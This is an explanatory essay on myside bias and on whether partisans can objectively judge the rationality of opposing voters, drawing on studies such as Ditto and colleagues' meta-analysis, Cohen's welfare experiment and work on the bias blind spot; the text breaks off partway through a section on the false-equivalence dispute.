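# Myside bias and whether judgements of opposing voters' rationality can be objective

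## The charge that opposing voters are irrational, and the terms needed to assess it

Supporters of one political party often attribute the votes of the other party's supporters to bad thinking, saying that they do not know the facts, will not listen to evidence or vote against their own interests. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied whether such a judgement can be right, and whether anyone should trust it when it comes from a partisan. Much of the psychological work concerns myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test hypotheses in a way that favours one's own prior opinions and attitudes. The great majority of people in experiments show this bias, so it is as relevant to the people making the judgement as to the voters they judge.

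Most of the research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and there is little doubt about who "the other side" is, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. For example, gun control sharply divides American partisans, but Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, that people in many other countries argue about it far less.

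The question became most pointed after the US presidential election of November 2016, in which Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton. Two months earlier, Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had published *The Rationality Quotient* with Richard West and Maggie Toplak, which describes a test of rational thinking. Stanovich later told the newsletter Beautiful Minds, in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, that the test measures 20 components, including reasoning about probabilities and avoiding overconfidence. After the election, people began writing to him with messages such as "We sure need your test now, don't we?" Organisers invited him to lecture and hinted that he might discuss the flawed thinking of Trump's voters. The organisers of one European conference also wanted him to explain the defective thinking of Brexit voters, who had voted that June for Britain to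 leave the European Union.

Stanovich responded to people who wanted him to confirm that Trump's voters were irrational in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Quillette, *Are Trump Voters Irrational?* He concluded that Trump's voters were not irrational, or at least were no less rational than Clinton's.

### Rational action and rational belief

Whether opposing voters are irrational depends on which of two kinds of rationality they are said to lack. Instrumental rationality is acting in the way that best achieves one's goals, whatever they are. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence and so tend to be true. In Stanovich's shorthand, the first concerns what to do and the second concerns what is true.

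Suppose a voter's only concern in a local election is keeping the district hospital open. She believes that one candidate will keep it open and the other will close it, but because the latter's name comes first on the ballot, she votes for him. Her vote is instrumentally irrational, and even a neighbour who wants the hospital closed can agree that it is. The definition allows any goal, including unselfish and non-financial ones. Stanovich relies heavily on this point in defending voters who seem to vote against their own financial interests.

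Suppose a voter believes that the hospital's death rate has doubled under the present council, and goes on believing it after reading audited figures that show it fell, though he has no reason to distrust them. That is a failure of epistemic rationality. If he then votes against the council to protect patients, the fault is in his belief, because the vote makes sense given what he believes. The woman who voted by ballot order, by contrast, may have had every fact right. Someone who calls both of them irrational is making two different complaints, and evidence for one does not support the other.

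Whether a voter's beliefs fit her evidence is a better test of her epistemic rationality than whether they are true, though it is harder to apply because an observer has to know what evidence she had. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, come close to equating epistemic rationality with being right when they write that epistemically rational beliefs must be true. But someone can reason well from misleading evidence and end up with a false belief, as when a careful newspaper prints a wrong figure and a reader has no way of knowing better. The philosopher Neil Levy makes this point in a 2021 review of Stanovich's work, which The Wright Initiative reprinted in *Only My Opinion Counts*. Someone can also arrive at a true belief through a lucky guess, or by looking only for facts that flatter his party. Stanovich himself says in the Quillette essay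 that a person can acquire a true fact in the wrong manner.

In *Asymmetrical Irrationality*, the philosopher Robin McKenna describes two people who disagree about crime. Catriona, who leans conservative, thinks it is rising, and Laurie, who leans liberal, thinks it is falling. Each has listened to people with politics similar to their own. One of them must be wrong, but it is much less clear that either is less rational, because they formed their beliefs in the same way. McKenna argues that the answer depends on which standard of rationality one applies. On an internalist standard, only considerations accessible to the believer count, so both may be rational. On an externalist standard, it also matters whether the believer generally gets things right, so the one with worse sources may be irrational without being in a position to notice. McKenna ties the internalist standard to blame, because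 it makes sense to reproach people only for mistakes they could have recognised. People who call their opponents irrational nearly always mean it as a reproach, which suggests that their charge has to meet the internalist standard.

### Myside bias and its neighbours

The definition of myside bias above follows *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013). When the favoured side is a political party or ideology, myside bias is usually called partisan bias. People easily mistake three other things for myside bias.

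Ignorance is a lack of relevant information, whereas a misinformed person has plenty of information, some of it false. Many writers use "confirmation bias" interchangeably with "myside bias", but Stanovich usefully separates them. In his usage, as Levy reports it, confirmation bias is a strategy of testing an idea by looking for evidence that would support it. A person can do this with an idea he cares nothing about, and it can be perfectly rational if he deals properly with contrary evidence. Motivated reasoning is processing information to reach a conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Hutmacher and colleagues take the underlying distinction from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who in 1990 separated accuracy goals, the wish to be correct, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. A person can have both at once.

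The differences are easier to see in an imaginary city where the mayor hired more police two years ago and residents now disagree about whether this reduced crime.

- Asha does not know that the mayor hired anybody. She is ignorant, and a leaflet would cure it.
- Colin has just moved in and has no view of the mayor or of policing. To check the idea, he looks up streets with new patrols where crime fell, and it never occurs to him to look for patrolled streets where it rose. This is confirmation bias. When a neighbour shows him the other streets, he gives them full weight and changes his mind.
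- Maria has believed for years that more police means less crime. She reads two equally careful studies with opposite results, and finds flaws only in the one that goes against her. This is myside bias.
- Tom has never had an opinion about policing, but he builds police stations, and the city will renew his contract only if the plan looks like a success. He talks himself into thinking that it worked. This is motivated reasoning, with no prior opinion for him to favour.

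Maria's case is the difficult one because two different causes could lead her to give the studies the same marks. She may have voted for the mayor and want to have been right, in which case she is reasoning from a motive, as Tom is. Or she may have seen a good deal of earlier evidence that police reduce crime, so a study finding the opposite seems to her probably mistaken. Researchers on motivated reasoning call this problem observational equivalence. It is especially bad in politics, where people's beliefs usually agree with what they would like to be true.

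Researchers have made some progress in separating the effects of prior beliefs and wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which the psychologists Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them grade the methods of a made-up study. Some participants saw the study's results before grading and some did not. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased grades. The reviewers concede that the separation is not clean, because a person may believe a policy works only because she would like it to, or support it only because she believes it works.

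Writers also disagree about whether the definition of myside bias should include a wish for the hypothesis to be true. Stanovich and Toplak include it, saying that the bias favours the hypothesis "we want to be true". The 2013 wording describes only a pattern of favouring one's own opinions, whatever the cause. This wider wording is more useful for judging voters, because an observer can sometimes document the pattern but can hardly ever see the wish. Under this wording, motivated reasoning is one possible cause of the bias. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, sets out the common view that support for a party motivates people to embrace beliefs that reflect well on it.

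Judging whether Maria has done anything wrong requires two more terms. A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before seeing new evidence. Bayesian updating means revising that prior by Bayes' rule, according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Since evidence can be unreliable, a person with a strong prior may correctly respond to a surprising report by doubting the report more than the claim. Two people with different priors can therefore both follow the rule, read the same report and still disagree.

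If two voters react differently to the same news, that does not by itself show that either is irrational. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) treats Bayesian revision as an optimal model against which to measure bias. Without such a standard, calling someone biased can mean little more than that they were not moved by the evidence that moved the speaker. Stanovich accepts that people may rely on a prior when they weigh new evidence, but in a 2020 Quillette essay, *The Bias that Divides Us*, he says the prior should come from earlier evidence and not from what they wish were true.

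### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about opposing voters tend to slide between these claims:

1. The opposing voters reason badly.
2. The person judging them reasons badly about them.
3. There is no fact of the matter to judge.

In his 2017 essay, Stanovich denies that Trump's voters reasoned worse than Clinton's, argues that the people who call Trump's voters irrational show myside bias themselves, and says that politics is "not the place to look for objective rightness or wrongness". None of these three claims follows from another.

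Testing the claim that opposing voters reason badly means examining how they form beliefs and make choices. The claim has an absolute and a comparative version. Oliver Traldi, who writes on political belief, notes that many commentators have come to accept the absolute version, that political beliefs are just irrational, which would apply to their own side too. The partisan charge is comparative. McKenna calls it the epistemic asymmetry thesis, which holds that one side of the political divide generally has rational views on political and politically charged scientific issues and the other side generally has irrational ones. If researchers found the two sides equally biased, that would count heavily against the asymmetry thesis, but it would not show that voters reason well. Stanovich's phrase "no less rational" is also comparative, and it is a weaker claim than "not irrational".

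Whether a judge is biased is a separate question from whether the voters being judged are irrational. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them. Stanovich's correspondents were debunking Trump's voters, and Stanovich in turn debunked his correspondents. But a biased judge can be right. A father who is sure that his daughter's rival cheated in an exam has poor grounds for thinking so, but the rival may still have cheated. Showing that the father is biased removes any reason to believe the accusation on his word, but somebody else has to investigate whether it is true.

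The claim that there is no fact of the matter is more radical. If there is no fact about whether Trump's voters were irrational, there is also no fact about whether they were as rational as Clinton's voters. The claim is implausible as an account of every vote, since the woman who wanted to save the hospital but voted by ballot order made a mistake. It is much more plausible for questions such as how much a candidate's bad character should count against policies one agrees with, because nobody has a formula for weighing the two.

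### What "objective" might mean

Someone who doubts that a partisan can judge opponents objectively may mean any of several things by "objectively". Suppose officials in an election recount have to classify a smudged ballot. Their decision may be objective in the sense that a fact about which candidate the voter meant to choose makes it true or false. It may be objective in the sense that it does not depend on the official's side, so that a Republican and a Democrat would classify the same ballot the same way. Or it may be objective in the sense that it applies a standard both sides accept, such as a rule the parties agreed on before the count that a mark touching two boxes counts for neither candidate.

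One of these can hold without the others. Officials who apply the agreed rule faithfully may reject a ballot even though the voter clearly had one candidate in mind. A Republican and a Democrat may agree on how to read a smudge and both be wrong. The voter had an intention even if no one can now recover it from the ballot.

The same holds for verdicts on voters' rationality. It is a matter of fact whether a man kept believing the death rate had doubled after reading figures to the contrary. Two partisans may still judge him differently, one calling him stubborn and the other sensibly wary of official statistics. Their disagreement shows that at least one verdict depends on the judge's side or that they apply different standards of wariness, but not that there is no fact of the matter.

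Judges who have a side can still reach a verdict that doesn't depend on it. Stanovich told Beautiful Minds that science works despite the biases of individual scientists because others with different biases check their results, and that this checking fails when all the investigators lean the same way. He thinks this is now true of much of American social science. His remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree carry out a study together. They have to agree in advance on what will count as evidence, so the method can provide a shared standard as well as a check on each side's bias. But it cannot create a fact where there is none. For example, two opposing teams might well agree on a questionnaire to score how sensibly people weigh character against policy, but the scores would measure the teams' compromise.

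## How partisans judge the reasoning of the other side

The people who wrote to Stanovich after the 2016 election thought that Trump's voters reasoned badly. Republicans think much the same of Democrats. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a poll of 951 American visitors to YourMorals.org, a website where people fill in questionnaires about morality. The visitors rated how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each rated the average member of the other party as substantially more biased than the average member of their own.

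People who seek out questionnaires about morality may care more about politics than most Americans do, so the poll is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. Respondents could also have taken "biased" to mean anything from watching only one news channel to ignoring proof. Other researchers have asked more precise questions.

### Supporters of Trump and Clinton in 2016

The objectivity illusion is the belief that one's own side sees the world as it is while the other side's views are products of bias. Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) studied it in *The objectivity illusion and voter polarization in the 2016 presidential election* by surveying voters during the last six weeks of the campaign. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Earlier on the day of the first presidential debate, 870 people answered a questionnaire.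 Just over half of them supported Clinton, about a third supported Trump, and 14% were undecided. The next day, 696 of them answered questions about the debate, and 509 answered more questions after the final debate, a little over three weeks later.

In the opening questionnaire, participants rated seven influences on the views of the average American Trump supporter and, separately, the average American Clinton supporter, from 1 (not at all influenced) to 7 (extremely influenced). Three were influences that ought to shape a vote: careful consideration, knowledge of facts and history, and the best interests of the country. The other four were biased media coverage, misinformation, propaganda and self-interest. Schwalbe and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the four bad influences from the average rating of the three good ones, so a score above zero means the rater thought the good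 influences outweighed the bad ones.

| Who did the rating | Score for the average Trump supporter | Score for the average Clinton supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | +1.31 | −2.85 |
| Clinton supporters | −3.09 | +1.20 |
| Undecided voters | −1.93 | −1.52 |

Across both camps, partisans gave their allies +1.24 and their adversaries −3.00 on average. The average gap was 1.38 times its standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap varied between people (d = 1.38). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about nine in ten partisans would have rated their own side above the other. The gap grew with commitment, from d = 0.99 among people who only leaned towards a candidate to 1.55 among strong supporters and 2.08 among very strong ones.

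Counting self-interest as a bad influence is questionable, because a selfish vote can be instrumentally rational. But leaving it out would widen the gap, since both camps saw less difference between the sides on self-interest than on any other influence.

The two camps gave nearly symmetrical ratings. Among leaners and strong supporters, the gap was about the same size for both. Among very strong supporters, it was somewhat larger for Trump supporters (6.43 points) than for Clinton supporters (5.57). When they rated personal traits, Trump's supporters saw the largest difference between the sides in patriotism. Clinton's supporters saw the largest differences in realism and political sophistication, so poor thinking was a more central complaint for them. But each camp thought the other was far more gullible than its own side.

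The most informative ratings in the table come from the 125 undecided voters, who thought that bad influences outweighed good ones for both camps, and only slightly more so for Trump's supporters. Their score for Trump's supporters was about 1.2 points from the one that Clinton's supporters gave and 3.2 points from the one that Trump's supporters gave themselves. Their score for Clinton's supporters was likewise much closer to the Trump camp's. Partisans therefore differed from undecided voters less in their low opinion of their opponents than in their high opinion of their allies. But the undecided voters were not neutral, because they disagreed with both camps and may have found them biased for the same reason that the camps found each other biased.

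Schwalbe and colleagues then looked at who people thought had won the debates. Among undecided voters, 62% thought Clinton won the first debate and 14% thought Trump did. Among Clinton's supporters, 93% thought she had won. Trump's supporters split, with 42% naming him and 33% naming her. For the final debate, 51% of undecided voters named Clinton and 16% named Trump, while 92% of Clinton's supporters named her and 61% of Trump's named him. Trump's supporters may look more even-handed than Clinton's only because Clinton debated better, as undecided voters thought. Relative to undecided voters, the two camps favoured their own candidates to a similar extent. The share of Clinton's supporters who named her was 31 points above the undecided share for the first debate and 41 points above it for the final one. The share of Trump's supporters who named him was 28 and 45 points above.

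People who began with a large gap between allies and adversaries behaved differently afterwards from people who began with a small one. Schwalbe and colleagues compared participants one standard deviation above the average gap with participants one standard deviation below it:

- They estimated that 91% of people with a large gap said their own candidate had won the debates, against 64% of people with a small gap.
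- When offered a book in a lottery, 16% of those with a large gap chose one favouring the opposing candidate, against 40% of those with a small gap.
- Over the 24 days, 1% of those with a large gap switched sides or became undecided, against 15% of those with a small gap.

These differences remained after Schwalbe and colleagues allowed for how strongly people had supported their candidate at the start. The data are only correlational, so they do not prove that thinking one's own side objective makes a person more partisan. People's ratings of influences also correlated closely (above 0.75) with their ratings of traits such as warmth and honesty, so some participants may simply have been agreeing with anything good about their own side and anything bad about the other.

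Two days before the election, Schwalbe and colleagues ran another study, with about 1,700 new participants, that partly addresses a different worry, that two raters may picture quite different people when they judge the "average Trump supporter". Everyone in this study judged one author, "Robert Miles", who had supposedly written a blog post explaining why he supported Trump or Clinton. The researchers invented both posts and tried to make them equally extreme and equally well argued. Undecided voters rated the two versions of Miles about the same, with scores close to zero, but partisans gave him +2.66 when he agreed with them and −1.57 when he did not. Since partisans had a particular argument in front of them, they were not merely reacting to rumours about the other side's typical voter. About one in seven participants in each camp, or slightly more, also described the average supporter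 of the opposing candidate as very or extremely evil.

### Unintelligent or immoral

The conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested this in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, using four studies with a total of 1,660 Americans. Participants rated both sides on 12 negative descriptions, six about unintelligence and six about immorality. The unintelligence descriptions were "not smart", "irrational", "illogical", "not thinking clearly", "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with". Only "not smart" is about intelligence in the ordinary sense, and the other five come close to calling opposing voters irrational.

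In all four studies, partisans on both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. In the first, 481 people estimated how many members of each group fitted each description, from 1 ("almost no one") to 7 ("almost everyone"). Opponents averaged 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality. The next study took place in North Carolina three weeks after a vote on six state constitutional amendments, which conservatives had generally supported and liberals had generally opposed. When participants explained why the other side had voted as it did, the averages were 4.18 and 3.19. The gap was narrower, at 4.35 against 3.98, in a sample of 633 Democrats and Republicans meant to represent the country. These results contradict Krauthammer's claim that liberals think conservatives are evil rather than stupid.

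These averages are close to the middle of a seven-point scale, so they describe people who suspect that many of their opponents reason badly but aren't sure that nearly all do. The representative sample is also less representative than it sounds, because Hartman and colleagues recruited 1,350 people but removed 501 for failing attention checks and another 216 who called themselves independents.

Other organisations' polls disagree about whether partisans more often call their opponents immoral or unintelligent. In a Pew poll that Hartman and colleagues cite, 55% of Republicans said that Democrats were more immoral than the average American, and 36% said that they were more unintelligent. Among Democrats, 47% said that Republicans were more immoral and 38% said that they were more unintelligent. But in an Axios poll that let people choose from a list of adjectives, both parties described their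 opponents as "ignorant" more often than as "evil". Hartman and colleagues suggest that Pew's wording may explain the disagreement, since about half of all Americans belong to the other side and it is unclear whom respondents pictured as average. Americans probably make both accusations often, and which one is more common probably depends on how the question is asked.

People also overestimate how harshly the other side judges them. In the last of the four studies, 176 Democrats and Republicans estimated how the average member of each party saw the other party, and then gave their own opinions. Both groups overestimated how negatively the parties saw each other, including how much their own party despised its opponents.

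Democrats and Republicans also overestimate how many of their opponents approve of acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as theft and animal abuse, according to a study by Curtis Puryear and colleagues that Neuroscience News reported in *Overestimation of Opponents' Immorality Fuels Political Divide*. Learning that even one opponent condemned such acts made people more willing to work with the other side. Researchers could measure the error in these judgements by asking opponents what they thought. They can't check a rating of "irrational" in the same way, because voters who reason badly are unlikely to say so.

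### Why opponents look biased

Lee Ross, one of the psychologists who ran the 2016 study, had proposed an explanation called naive realism with Andrew Ward twenty years earlier. A person takes her own view to be a direct perception of how things are, so she expects other open-minded people who look at the same facts to agree with her. When someone disagrees, she may conclude that he lacks the facts, has reasoned badly, or is biased by his ideology or interests.

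Suppose Maria, who believes more police means less crime, meets a neighbour who disagrees. She assumes he has not seen the figures and gives him a leaflet. He reads it and still disagrees. She thinks she is only reporting what the figures show, so her own view does not seem to need explaining, and she looks for something wrong with him.

People like Maria may reach the last step too quickly because they overestimate what the other side has heard. In surveys reported in *Political polarization* (2023), researchers showed people in Hong Kong and the United States news stories that favoured one political camp or the other. In Hong Kong, pro-democracy respondents had heard of the stories favouring their camp 94% of the time, and pro-establishment respondents had heard of them 73% of the time. Pro-democracy respondents called these stories "common knowledge" 71% of the time, and chose the more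 careful answer, that most people on their own side had heard of the story, only 4% of the time. Pro-establishment respondents made much the same mistake about stories that favoured them. The error was modest, since most opponents had heard of most of the stories. But someone who wrongly assumes that an opponent knows a fact has ruled out the most innocent explanation for their disagreement, that the opponent has never heard it.

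Some evidence from 2016 also fits naive realism. After the debates, Schwalbe and colleagues used a program to sort participants' written comments into flat statements of fact, such as "Trump is right", and statements marked as opinion, such as with "I think". People with a larger gap between allies and adversaries tended to use more flat statements, though the relation was weak (a correlation of 0.16). In a conference poster, *Overcoming the Objectivity Illusion* (2018), the same three psychologists reported that partisans who read an opponent's post thought him less biased when he framed his views as personal opinions. Some of the effect remained a month later. This makes sense if readers see a flat claim as contradicting plain reality but take "I think" to describe only the writer.

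Naive realism explains why an opponent looks biased. Most people have heard that everyone is biased, but *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that they mostly do not apply this to themselves. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, including judging new evidence by one's existing views, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each. They gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably think themselves more analytical than the average American, so another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85). Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought themselves less biased than other travellers.

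The students admitted to procrastinating and fearing public speaking at least as much as their classmates. Pronin and colleagues think people admit failings they can notice in themselves. Someone putting off an essay knows he is doing it, but someone who reads a study too harshly because it contradicts him notices only the study's flaws. The biases people denied were also more embarrassing, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations, concluding that both contribute.

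Telling people about a bias does little to make them see it in themselves. In another experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on qualities such as objectivity and consideration for others. Pronin and colleagues then explained that most people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate the ratings had been. Of the 79, only 24% said that their ratings might be too favourable, while 63% said that they were accurate and 13% that they were too modest. Some really were better than average, but at most about 46 of the 91 could have been.

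In a later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) adds another explanation for the blind spot besides naive realism and the wish to think well of oneself. People judge their own bias largely by looking inward, although bias tends to work unconsciously. Maria searches her mind for a wish to protect her opinion, finds none and concludes she has judged the studies fairly. She cannot search her neighbour's mind, so she judges him by his conclusions, which look wrong to her.

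Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that intelligence does not reduce the bias blind spot. People who scored higher on several measures of cognitive sophistication, including questionnaires about enjoying hard thinking and being willing to consider opposing views, had if anything slightly larger blind spots. This is unusual, since most biases that psychologists study are weaker, or at least no stronger, in people with higher cognitive ability. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) discusses the possibility that people with a large blind spot might really be less biased than others, and know it. West, Meserve and Stanovich tested their participants on the biases themselves and found little support for this, because the size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased that person was. A partisan who feels sure that his opponents are the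 biased ones therefore cannot cite his intelligence as evidence that he has judged the matter fairly.

The blind spot appears in more recent work too, and it matters whom people compare themselves with. Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased*, asked participants about people they knew personally as well as an average stranger. Participants thought themselves considerably less biased than somebody they disliked. The dislike need not have been political, but American partisans often dislike each other, so some of what looks like an assessment of opponents' reasoning may be hostility.

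Most of this evidence is American. Pronin and colleagues mention one early exception, a survey in Northern Ireland about the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement. Nationalists and Unionists each thought the other side was more prone to biases such as letting emotion override reason and distorting the past to suit itself. The researchers described this as work in progress and gave no figures, so it shows only that the pattern is not limited to Democrats and Republicans.

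### Whether either accusation is true

Mutual accusations of irrationality don't show that both sides are wrong about each other. Whether both accusations can be true depends on whether each side is claiming that the other is less rational than itself or simply that the other is irrational.

The two parties in the YourMorals poll made opposite claims about how they compared, so at most one is right. The poll cannot show which, because each party would probably have given the same answer whether or not it was right. But if each side claims only that the other is biased, both may well be right. The undecided voters of 2016 thought both sides were biased, and if they were correct, partisans' mistake was to think their own side was not.

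Schwalbe and colleagues use the term "objectivity illusion" for the belief that one's own views, unlike the other side's, are free of any influence from preconceptions. They do not mean that partisans' ratings are necessarily wrong, or equally wrong, and they accept that in many disagreements the facts support one side better than the other.

Partisans on both sides may also accuse each other of poor reasoning when one side does perform better at a particular task. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* reports that Democrats did better at telling true headlines from false ones but were no better at recognising when their own answers were unreliable. If a Democrat and a Republican had each called the other side worse at spotting false news, the Democrat would therefore have been closer to the truth. Judging headlines is only one skill, however, and doing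 better at it does not make one party's voters more rational in general.

Ratings of opponents' reasoning measure how many partisans think the other side reasons badly and how strongly they believe it. To test whether they are right, researchers have to give both sides the same task and compare the results. Ditto and colleagues made this comparison by pooling 51 experiments on partisan bias.

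## How myside bias is measured, and whether one party shows more of it

All 51 experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled have a matched-information design, in which researchers show people the same material, change only its political direction and see whether the ratings change too. Maria found flaws only in the study that contradicted her, but an observer who saw only her marks could not tell whether she was biased, because that study might have been the worse one. Comparing her marks with those of a neighbour who holds the opposite opinion would not help much, since one of the two might just be a better judge of studies. The observer could instead swap the results of the two studies and leave their methods alone. Maria's complaints would then stay with the same methods if she was judging the methods, and move to whichever study now contradicted her if she was judging the results.

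### Swapping the results of a study

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, made this kind of swap with research on the death penalty. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong opinions, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, invented by the psychologists, of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. For some students, the before-and-after study found that the death penalty worked and the comparison of neighbours found that it didn't. For the rest, the results were reversed. The students read critics' objections to each study, then rated how well the researchers had conducted it, from −8 to 8.

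Supporters of the death penalty gave an average rating of 1.5 to the study that found a deterrent effect and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents rated both studies negatively, but gave a lower rating to the one that contradicted them (−2.1, compared with −0.3). Since each method appeared with each result, the quality of the methods cannot explain these gaps.

Lord and colleagues concluded that people tend to accept evidence that supports their views at face value and examine opposing evidence critically. The flaws people find in opposing evidence may be real, but they do not look as hard for flaws in supporting evidence.

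The students also said that reading both studies had pushed them further towards the opinion they started with. This result, attitude polarisation, became famous, but it is weaker than the result about ratings because the students were estimating their own change of mind. A follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), found that mixed evidence only occasionally makes people's views more extreme. A voter who rates unwelcome evidence poorly may therefore still be influenced by it.

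The design rests on what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the principle of invariance, that a change irrelevant to a judgement should not alter it. A patient who would accept an operation that saves 90 people in 100 should not refuse it on hearing that 10 in 100 die. Likewise, whether a finding pleases liberals or conservatives has no bearing on how well the research was done, so it should not change how people rate the method. Most people seem to accept this. When Ditto's team described results of this kind to 401 Americans, more than 90% called them evidence of bias, whatever their own politics.

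### Swapping the party that supports a policy

Researchers can also keep a policy the same and vary who is said to support it. Cohen did this with welfare in *Party Over Policy* (2003). He picked 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong feelings about welfare and gave them what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed state policy. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and two years of college tuition. In the strict version, the family received $250 a month for at most 18 months, partial medical insurance and little else. No existing American programme was more generous than the first version or stricter than the second.

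Half the students read that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy. For the other half, the percentages were swapped. All the students rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Who rated the policy | Which party supported it | Generous policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Democrats | 5.22 | 5.70 |
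| Liberals | Republicans | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives | Democrats | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 6.13 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare policy backed by Democrats much better than a lavish one backed by Republicans. Conservatives gave the highest rating in the table to lavish welfare payments backed by Republicans.

The students could tell the policies apart. In follow-up experiments, when some students read about both kinds of policy with no mention of parties, liberals preferred the generous one (4.75 against 3.31) and conservatives preferred the strict one (4.71 against 3.00). Party labels did not make students careless either. Conservatives who saw the labels remembered about as many details as those who did not, and liberals who thought they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who thought they knew little.

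The newspaper report also quoted politicians arguing for and against the policy, so the students may have been responding to those arguments. Cohen therefore gave 29 liberals a version with only the percentages. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous policy lowered its average rating from 5.20 to 4.07. The party's position had an effect on its own, but it left these liberals roughly neutral about generous welfare rather than opposed to it.

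Cohen asked students in the first experiment what had shaped their opinions. They rated the influence of the proposal's details 5.71 out of 7 and their own philosophy of government 5.88, but "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" only 3.25. They expected other people, especially their opponents, to follow their parties. The students showed this bias blind spot in an experiment where Cohen knew what had changed their opinions.

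Party loyalty may have less influence on other voters than on Cohen's students. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, which found that people with clear information about a policy were less likely to let their party decide for them. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students followed their party despite having clear information, but he had deliberately chosen committed partisans, so his results probably exaggerate how much ordinary voters follow their party.

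### What the 51 experiments found

Ditto and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles, book chapters and dissertations for experiments like these. They kept those that met four conditions:

- The two versions had to be the same apart from their politics. Persuasive essays that made different arguments for each side did not qualify.
- The researchers had to place participants on a scale from left to right and test people from both ends.
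- Participants had to judge the material itself, such as a study's methods or a politician's behaviour. Asking only what they now thought of the death penalty was not enough.
- The participants had to be in the United States.

Forty-eight articles qualified, but only 11 contained enough detail to separate liberals from conservatives, so the team asked the other articles' authors for their data. The final analysis covered 51 experiments from 38 articles, with 18,815 participants.

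Each result is a correlation (r) between whether the material favoured a participant's side and how highly the participant rated it. Zero means no bias. The average was .245, which psychologists would call small to medium. If ratings followed bell curves, then in about 64 of 100 random pairs, the person who saw the version friendly to their side would give a higher rating than the person who saw the hostile version. With no bias, the figure would be 50.

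Liberals averaged .235 and conservatives .255, or about 63 and 65 times in 100. The team also calculated the difference between the two sides within each experiment, and these differences averaged .009 (95% confidence interval −.020 to .038). A gap that small would be too slight for anyone to notice in conversation. In his Quillette essay, Stanovich used an earlier version of this analysis, with 41 experiments, to argue that Republicans are no more prone to myside bias than Democrats. But the team last searched for experiments in December 2016, so hardly any of them can have tested Trump's voters as a group.

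Of the 51 experiments, the two best known found the most bias, with an r of .70 in Cohen's welfare experiment and .64 in the death penalty experiment. Both were small and used students chosen for their strong opinions. Anyone who knows only these two will think partisans are far more biased than they usually are. The average across all 51 may also be too high, because the 42 published experiments averaged .27 and the nine unpublished ones only .14. The two political sides looked about equally biased in both sets.

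Bias also varied a lot between experiments. In one, participants who watched the same video of a protest were more likely to think it fitted the legal definition of intimidation if they opposed the protesters' cause (r = .37). In another, participants thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it (r = .19). Students who judged whether marks on ballots were valid votes hardly favoured their own party (r = .04).

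The comparison between the two sides varied too, even on a single topic. In an experiment on gun control by Kahan, Peters and colleagues, conservatives showed much more bias than liberals (.35 against .07). In another, by MacCoun and Paletz, liberals showed bias (.27), while conservatives gave higher ratings to the version that suited liberals (−.25). A commentator could cite either experiment alone as proof that one side is more biased. Ditto and colleagues tested whether the type of participant, the topic and several other features explained this variation, and none clearly did.

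### The dispute over false equivalence

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) argued that the experiments could not support the meta-analysis's conclusion. Their most important objection is that the experiments mostly used issues likely to bias both sides, such as the death penalty. Most of the researchers wanted to show that partisan bias exists, not to compare liberals with conservatives, so an issue where only conservatives had a reason to resist the evidence would have suited them poorly. If there are many such issues, the experiments would have missed them, and the two sides would look more alike than they are.

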